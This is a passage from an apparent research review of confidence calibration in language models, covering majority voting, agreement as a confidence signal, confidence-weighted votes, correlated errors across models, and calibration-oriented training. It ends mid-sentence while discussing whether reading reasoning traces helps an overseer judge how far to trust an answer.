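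A model also makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two averages cover different problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was wrong at least twice on 117 problems with reasoning off and on 25 with it on. When the study kept only problems that both versions got wrong at least twice, the average was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons, leaving out a tenth that had only seven such problems. Most of the nine differences are too uncertain to mean much alone, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction.

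Errors in the benchmark's answers could also explain the pattern, and are hard to rule out. If the listed answer to a problem is wrong, a better model's samples will agree more often on the correct answer, which will be marked wrong. Such problems would be common among those that a strong model still "fails", though they probably can't account for the whole pattern.

In the Qwen3 models, agreement ranked answers slightly worse with thinking enabled than with it disabled. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, AUROC was 0.805 with thinking enabled and 0.869 with it disabled for the 8B model, and 0.830 and 0.893 for the 32B model. By contrast, Welch and colleagues found that agreement usually ranked answers better after a reasoning prompt than when models answered immediately. The apparent conflict may arise because the Qwen3 models still wrote out some working with thinking disabled,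 about 1,400 tokens per problem compared with 6,300 with it enabled.

The result also provides little evidence about what happens as models think for longer and longer. In an experiment the study cites, Ghosal et al. (2025) forced reasoning models to continue past the point where they would normally stop, and the models' answers became more varied and less accurate.

On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples closed a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy in both reasoning models and the others, although one would expect voting to help less when mistakes coincide. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, but they were already right about 95% of the time. Reasoning makes a vote less likely to correct the answer to a problem that the model usually gets wrong, but it also leaves fewer such problems. The share of problems with fewer than half the samples right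 averaged 37% with reasoning off and 14% with it on.

### How often is a high-agreement answer right?

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited agreement as a confidence score. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1, none of them a reasoning model, and collected 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. These are the results for GPQA:

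| | Average agreement rate | Majority right | Correlation of agreement with being right | Majority wrong when agreement is 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself most, but its agreement was the least informative about whether an answer was right. Its correlation between agreement and correctness was practically the same as nano's, so the better comparison is with mini on the same questions, where gpt-4.1's correlation was lower on both benchmarks. Ding couldn't establish which model versions the participants had used, so he repeated part of the test using known versions on 48 questions. Again gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than mini did (0.89 against 0.82), and both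 were right 48% of the time.

Across all the models, prompts and benchmarks, the correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but never above 0.6. This understates how well agreement predicts correctness, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome usually can't reach 1. If 17% of answers are right, as for gpt-4.1 on AIME, a score with no ties that separates right from wrong answers perfectly has a correlation of only about 0.65. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and reported AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85, which range from poor to fairly good.

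In a smaller test, Ding put the 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement (0.94) but was right less often than Sonnet 4.6 (58% against 63%). The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet, so agreement can be a strong signal in some models.

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and gpt-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 48 questions. But gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content after shuffling on only 35% of the questions, so many of its votes must have depended on position.

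Zhang and colleagues asked why samples agree on wrong answers. One possibility is the biased coin: on each question the model has fixed preferences among the answers, and every sample is an independent draw. Alternatively, samples taken together might agree more than fixed preferences can explain. To find out, the researchers estimated the preferences from other batches of samples for the same question, simulated independent votes, and compared the agreement in wrong majorities:

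coverage = agreement predicted from fixed preferences / agreement observed

Coverage was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME for the gpt-4.1 models, and about 100% on both benchmarks for five open models. Wrong majorities in the open models are therefore like the 60% to 40% example, where every sample has the same bias toward one answer.

The remainder in the gpt-4.1 data may arise because Ding's participants wrote their own prompts. Suppose one person's prompt makes the model choose answer A 90% of the time and another's makes it choose B 90% of the time. Each batch has 90% agreement, but the pooled preferences are 50% each and predict much less agreement. Zhang and colleagues could more than account for the remainder on AIME when they let preferences vary between batches. Their method doesn't explain why a model prefers a wrong answer.

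Agreement is an even weaker sign that an answer is right when small models face questions that are too hard for them. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The table gives the share of majority answers that were right.

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
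| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama's top group has only 35 questions, so the differences in its column could easily be due to chance. Single Llama samples were right 27.3% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. Its samples seem to agree because the model tends to pick particular options, whether or not they are correct.

Bahuguna also reports that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the many losses were small while a few questions gained as much as 70 points. Any question that a model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right counts as harmed, and a weak model has many of those. For example, if 20% of samples give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one, a large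 vote cuts the chance of being right from 20% to almost zero. Bahuguna notes that Chen et al. (2024) had already found that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, which they also attributed to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

### Better ranking, but errors that are harder to see

The results in favour of agreement and those against it are compatible. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its agreement rate is always either 90% or 50%. A change such as longer reasoning then improves its accuracy from 60% to 85%:

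| | Right, 90% agreement | Right, 50% agreement | Wrong, 90% agreement | Wrong, 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| After | 80 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The AUROC of agreement rises slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70, and the share of high-agreement answers that are wrong falls from 14% to 9%, which helps a user who accepts only those answers. But a reviewer who checks only the low-agreement answers would have found 35 of the 40 mistakes before and now finds 7 of the 15. The model no longer makes most of the mistakes that disagreement used to expose, and 8 of the 15 that remain have high agreement.

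Recent models also seem to give many of their wrong answers consistently. Bahuguna describes a test by Zhang et al. (2026) of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models were right about nine times in ten. When the researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, 60% of the errors still came with at least 80% agreement.

High agreement among samples is a better reason to stop sampling than to trust the answer. Ding used samples that the participants had already collected to simulate a rule that stops once the samples agree. The rule used about 20 samples per question on average, compared with 50 for the full vote, and made no more errors. Once the samples clearly favor one answer, further samples will mostly repeat it, whether it is right or wrong.

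### Weighting votes by confidence

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested whether giving more weight to the traces in which a model is more certain could let a correct minority answer win the vote. It tried seven weighting methods, using signals such as trace length, token probabilities and probes, on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Without correction for the number of tests, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

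The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With only eight samples and similar weights, a minority can rarely outweigh a majority.

Answer probability was a particularly unreliable signal. The study fitted a formula that combined six signals, including agreement and trace length, to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so a higher probability counted against an answer when reasoning was on. One reason may be that, after a long trace, answer probability mostly reflects how firmly the trace has converged on an answer, right or wrong.

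The negative weight applies to answers that look alike on the other five signals, so it doesn't mean that high-probability answers are wrong more often overall. The reversal appeared only in the 8B model. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative both with reasoning off (−0.080) and with it on (−0.379).

Bahuguna gives a more direct reason why these probabilities can't settle a vote. When a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the majority, the model still typically gave that sample's answer odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best option. Across questions, right answers had such extreme odds slightly more often than wrong ones. But voting means choosing among samples for the same question, and there was no detectable difference among those. The test covered only the answer itself, so token probabilities earlier in the trace might still help.

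The best-known method that uses them is DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each token i, it measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) × Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

The sum covers the k most likely tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms, so Cᵢ is high. DeepConf averages these values over part of the trace, such as the last 2,048 tokens, and can use the averages either to weight the votes or to discard the least confident traces. The table gives accuracy in percent with 512 traces per problem. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

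| | One trace | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The weighted vote here uses average confidence over the whole trace, and it stayed within 0.4 points of the plain vote in all 14 pairs of model and benchmark. This is consistent with the 280 failed combinations, none of which discarded traces. Discarding 90% of the traces can change the result far more, for better or worse. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses for gpt-oss-120b to problems on which the model is confidently wrong.

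The gains are uncertain because HMMT has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to about four problems and the largest loss to about one. Fu and colleagues repeated every vote 64 times, redrawing the traces from one fixed pool, but this repetition doesn't make up for having so few problems. Mallappa's test of DeepConf suggests that some of the gain may also come from favouring shorter traces. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found almost no benefit on web-browsing tasks, where the best version of DeepConf succeeded 43.8% of the time and a plain vote succeeded 43.2% of the time.

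DeepConf's savings in computation are more consistent. One version abandons a trace when its confidence drops too low and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On the mathematics benchmarks, it used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full vote and never lost more than 0.9 points of accuracy.

### Overruling the majority

Choosing better among existing samples can't help if none of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 responses per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 responses was right in only 43% of cases.

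They then generated eight more answers in various ways and replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. Such a rule can correct mistakes and also introduce them:

change in accuracy = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) / number of questions

More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the vote, as one would expect if the new samples tend toward the same answers as the old ones. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When six of the eight programs agreed, they corrected 2.6 answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong. Running a program does the arithmetic and the search correctly, though the program can contain the same misunderstanding as the reasoning.

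Adding a more accurate second model corrected up to 9.0 answers per 100, but no combination was clearly better than the second model alone. When either of the other models helped the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters, the combination was less accurate than a vote over the helper's eight answers alone. In the remaining pair, the combination had no clear advantage over the stronger model. Adding a less accurate model changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, which could be chance.

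Ma and Zhang also found that requiring more of the eight answers to agree didn't consistently make the replacements more reliable, although few cases met the stricter requirement, which limits the evidence. For web agents, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* found that using a model as an arbiter helped most when the votes were divided and could do harm when they already agreed.

### When votes from different models help

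Votes from different models help when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. If their mistakes coincide, extra voters add very little. For n voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, and ten with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6. Adding more models can't raise the total above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

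*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models trained on similar data or with similar architectures tend to make correlated errors. It describes this with a hidden score for each model j on each question:

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

U is the same for every model and represents what makes a question misleading for all of them, while ξⱼ is particular to one model. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. Adding models averages out the ξⱼ but not U. On a yes-or-no question, if every model is wrong 30% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the majority will be wrong about 23% of the time even with an unlimited number of models.

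Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this kind of model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. They estimated the correlations from half the questions and predicted how well committees would do on the other half. Predictions that allowed for shared errors explained 96.7% of the variation, compared with 84.0% for those that assumed independence.

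Models from competing companies share mistakes too. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong in Ding's small test, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with an expected 38%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the vote's shortfall probably comes from giving weak models an equal vote, and the best model is harder to identify before the test.

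When several voters come from the same family of models, *Hidden Clones* suggests taking a vote within each family and then counting each family's result as one vote. This should help if some families are much larger than others and each family is right more often than not. If all the families are the same size, counting by family doesn't help, and it can lose information about how divided each family was.

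## Can training or earlier stopping keep confidence in line with accuracy?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy if the reward depends on that confidence. The improvement is largest on questions similar to those used in training. Stopping the reasoning earlier saves computation, but there is little evidence that it makes confidence more accurate.

### Why the usual reward encourages guessing

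Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The reward for an answer is the same whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence in it. Declining to answer also gets 0, so a guess can't do worse, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05.

Most benchmarks create the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who want high scores on these benchmarks end up with models that guess. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering then earns on average:

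expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise decline. A threshold of 50% means a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means it loses 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use these penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

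Some direct evidence indicates that reasoning training makes models less likely to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with no proper answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is per kilogram and the user hasn't given the dog's weight. On these questions, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were developed from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the models often invented the missing information.

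The developers of both reasoning models had fine-tuned them on written traces, so this comparison isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example responses and then from preferences between responses, but it got worse after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

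Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it became more accurate, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of incomplete math problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning traces often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, part of the problem is what training rewards rather than an inability to notice missing information.

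Developers can also reward abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model scores higher on average by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstention could cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

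### Making honest confidence pay

Another approach is to have the model state a confidence, q, and subtract its squared error from the reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average is:

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

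The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true one. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose that answers like "2005" for the year of John Mylopoulos's fellowship are right 20% of the time. Giving such an answer with 20% confidence scores 0.04 on average, while giving it with 90% confidence scores 0.04 − 0.49 = −0.45. A different year with a 10% chance of being right would score only 0.01 on average, even if the model stated 10% confidence.

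The reward needs both parts. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, can cause the same problem. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would then score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

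Because p² is never negative, this reward trains a model to answer and report low confidence when it is probably wrong, rather than to decline. A user who wants the model to abstain has to set a confidence cutoff.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed this reward, which they called RLCR, and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence score. The table compares the RLCR-trained model with the same model before training, a version trained with the usual reward, and that version plus a second 7B model that judged its answers.

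| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the usual reward, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is what it would be if the model stated 100% confidence every time (1 − 0.63 = 0.37 on HotpotQA and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46 on other tasks). Its average confidence before training was about 93%, so training probably raised confidence by about 7 points on both kinds of question. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA but by less than 1 point elsewhere. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore improved calibration on HotpotQA, the training task,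 and worsened it on other tasks.

RLCR brought ECE on HotpotQA close to zero while barely reducing accuracy. The missing paragraphs may have made this easier, since a model can learn to lower its confidence when it can't find a relevant passage. On the other datasets, ECE was less than half what it was with the usual reward, but it was still 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that ECE often remains high in absolute terms. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

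A second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave similar results. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the usual reward. On other subjects, it was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the usual reward. Adding a short round of supervised training on examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR reduced ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

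Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Giving the ordinary model the same instruction to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Prompting for slow thinking helped more in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, but the ordinary model's training here had left it stating nearly 100% confidence on everything.

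### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLCR makes models less accurate because training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Their method, DCPO, uses correctness to train only the reasoning and answer, and calibration to train only the words that state the confidence. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the share of sampled answers to the same question that were right. These are their averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off:

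| | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Usual reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR lowers accuracy by less than one point on average. Ma and colleagues emphasize a larger drop on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems. The usual reward gave 60.4% accuracy when the model didn't have to state its confidence, which suggests that much of the loss came from asking it to do so.

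Their theoretical argument also has two weaknesses. They treat the model's accuracy as fixed when deriving the direction in which calibration training pushes it. But raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so training for accuracy and training for calibration needn't conflict. They also claim that the usual reward drives a model to put all its probability on one correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward, so they have shown only that the reward doesn't prevent this concentration. In their experiment, average confidence did rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98 with the usual reward.

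Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that RLCR did not lower accuracy. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was right 65.3% of the time with RLCR and 64.2% with the usual reward. But they also found that the model rarely states low confidence, which limits what RLCR can teach it. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" gets little chance to learn when 30% is right.

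After training, the RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised training, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one a target of 30%, so the targets still average 60%. They choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state the target confidence after every chosen answer, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

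| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Usual reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The usual reward again slightly improved calibration on the kind of task used in training and worsened it on other kinds. CalibSFT also lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all four other reward methods. But the best result on unfamiliar tasks still had a calibration error of about 17 points.

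Other groups have also had trouble changing a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned RLCR-style run on Qwen3-14B in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised training from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence directly from the model rather than from written numbers, so that training can adjust it smoothly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restores calibration with supervised training after reinforcement learning.

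Most of these methods produce a single confidence estimate at the end. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before thinking and again afterwards, with a separate target for each estimate. This could help detect unjustified increases during reasoning, because users can see how much confidence changed and developers can check whether such changes usually precede correct answers.

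### Errors the model makes every time

A model can learn to predict its own accuracy either by learning which topics it is good at or by learning to detect when it is undecided between several answers. The second method should carry over to new subjects, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, each with a probe on its activations, to predict how much probability the model would give to the right option of a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the probe's prediction had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out from training.

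The researchers then compared the predictions with a measure of consistency based on entropy, H:

consistency = 1 − H / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it gives one option all the probability. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 97% and each of the three others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, the same as if the 97% option were right, but its accuracy on the question is 1%.

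On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with actual accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics that were new to it, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong, and it never predicted accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

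Yax and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested models on other datasets. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on arithmetic, but on science and medicine their predictions followed consistency more closely. This tendency grew stronger the further a question was from the training data. Consistency tracking also emerged earlier in training.

Models often repeatedly give the same wrong answer, as gpt-4.1 did on hard science questions. If calibration training mainly teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, its stated confidence will take less compute than sampling many answers but will miss the same errors. To fix this, developers would need examples of the model's consistent errors, with the right answers, from the subjects where people will use it.

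It's unclear how far this applies to reasoning models. The models in the experiment were small and made their predictions before answering, whereas a reasoning model might find an objection to its first answer while thinking. Consistency is also a useful signal when the model is usually right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains confidence on whether a model's sampled answers agree, without an answer key. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the method's calibration error stayed fairly stable as accuracy fell, although the training and test questions came from the same source.

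### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Calibration training usually needs correct answers from outside the model, as *Position* (2026) points out. Some methods for improving accuracy don't need them. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the majority. Other methods reward the model for low entropy, which means it puts most of the probability on a few continuations.

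Both methods can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and on each one 60% of its samples give one answer and 40% give another. The majority answer is right on 70 questions and the minority answer on the other 30, so a single sample is right 54% of the time. If training on the majority answer succeeds completely, every sample will give that answer, and accuracy will rise to 70%.

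But the agreement rate will rise from 60% to 100%, taking it from 10 points below the accuracy of the majority answers to 30 points above. The model no longer gives the right answer to any of the other 30 questions, so more samples can't recover those answers.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply as problems get harder. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that training on a wrong majority reinforces the error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors that come from drawing too few samples from errors in the model's own preferences. More sampling removes only the first kind.

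*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy and reports better results on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. It warns that overconfidence can make the method "fail catastrophically", but says the model is well calibrated overall because its confidence correlates with accuracy. This correlation doesn't establish good calibration, since confidence can correlate with accuracy and still be too high. Papers on this kind of training deal mainly with accuracy and with cases where the majority answer is wrong, so there are strong theoretical reasons to expect harm to calibration but few direct measurements of it.

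### Stopping when the answer settles

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for stopping a model when further reasoning is unlikely to add anything. The method splits the reasoning trace into steps at paragraph breaks and uses probes on the model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model would give the same answer now as it would with the full budget. The model stops and answers when the estimate, averaged over ten steps, passes a threshold.

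"Calibration" refers to the threshold, which Wu and colleagues choose on a separate set of questions so that, with high probability, the average error of the stopping decisions stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On such questions, the method used up to 60% fewer thinking tokens while preserving performance. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, it saved up to 20%, and at worst it was as efficient as a fixed token limit.

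This is evidence that stopping early saves computation, but not that it improves calibration. A trace that has settled on a wrong answer also looks finished, so stopping gpt-oss-20b once it had settled on 2005 would have produced the same mistake sooner. Wu and colleagues also describe a probe for whether the current answer is right, but it needs labelled answers, and the model never answers some questions correctly, however long it thinks. The rule that stops sampling once votes agree has the same limitation.

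Stopping earlier might still prevent some overconfidence, because several models attempted more factual questions they couldn't answer when they thought longer. A low limit on thinking for factual questions and a high one for mathematics would fit that evidence, though the best limit varies by model. Researchers would have to compare confidence and accuracy with and without a stopping rule to show that it improves calibration.

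### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Recalibration rescales a model's stated confidence to match its past accuracy on similar questions, without changing the model. Rescaling alone can't make confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but a correction that uses extra information can.

There is good evidence that recalibration works. In the HotpotQA experiment, using a second model to judge the answers cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.07, and from 0.46 to 0.24 on other datasets. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the answering model's activations with a larger model's judgments of whether each reasoning step supports the conclusion. The method uses a single trace and doesn't retrain the answering model. The paper reports up to 45% lower ECE than earlier methods and an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC.

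A weak corrector may barely improve calibration. When Ma and colleagues trained a small network on token statistics, ECE on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.370 to 0.363, and the average across their five mathematics benchmarks rose slightly. A full language model that reads the answer has much more information to use.

Correcting confidence separately for each thinking budget makes sense because the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy at different budgets. For example, a model might always state 95% confidence but be right 70% of the time with a small budget and 85% with a large one. A single correction based on equal numbers of both would replace 95% with 77.5%, which is too high for the small budget and too low for the large one. Separate corrections would replace it with 70% and 85%. There seem to be no direct tests of this, although the calculation is simple and needs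 only questions with known answers at each budget. Training with CalibSFT offers some of the same benefit. It lowered ECE at every budget tested on AIME 2026, from 0.227 to 0.110 at 10,000 tokens.

### Asking for rival answers first

Asking a model to list rival answers before it states its confidence is even easier, but the evidence for it is indirect. Considering reasons against an answer improved people's calibration, and removing alternatives from a reasoning trace made R1-Distill more overconfident. Neither result shows that asking a model for alternatives would help, and the model might list weak rivals, dismiss them, and become more confident.

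Putting several candidate answers side by side before a model commits to one might help by weakening its bias towards its own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) proposes a correction for this bias that requires no retraining.

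Prompts can at least change how often a model declines to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. The prompt increased appropriate abstention in both chat and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary refusals. This helps with questions that have no answer, but a model that is confidently wrong about an ordinary fact may not detect that any of the described situations applies.

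## Does reading the reasoning help an overseer judge how far to trust an answer?

Reading the reasoning helps an overseer (a person or model that judges whether to trust a system's output) most when the trace contains an open doubt or a claim that the overseer can check. A confident tone alone should barely change the overseer's mind, because models also write confident traces for many of their wrong answers.

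Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. It writes a confident trace for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a confident trace is 0.95/0.85, so by Bayes' rule:

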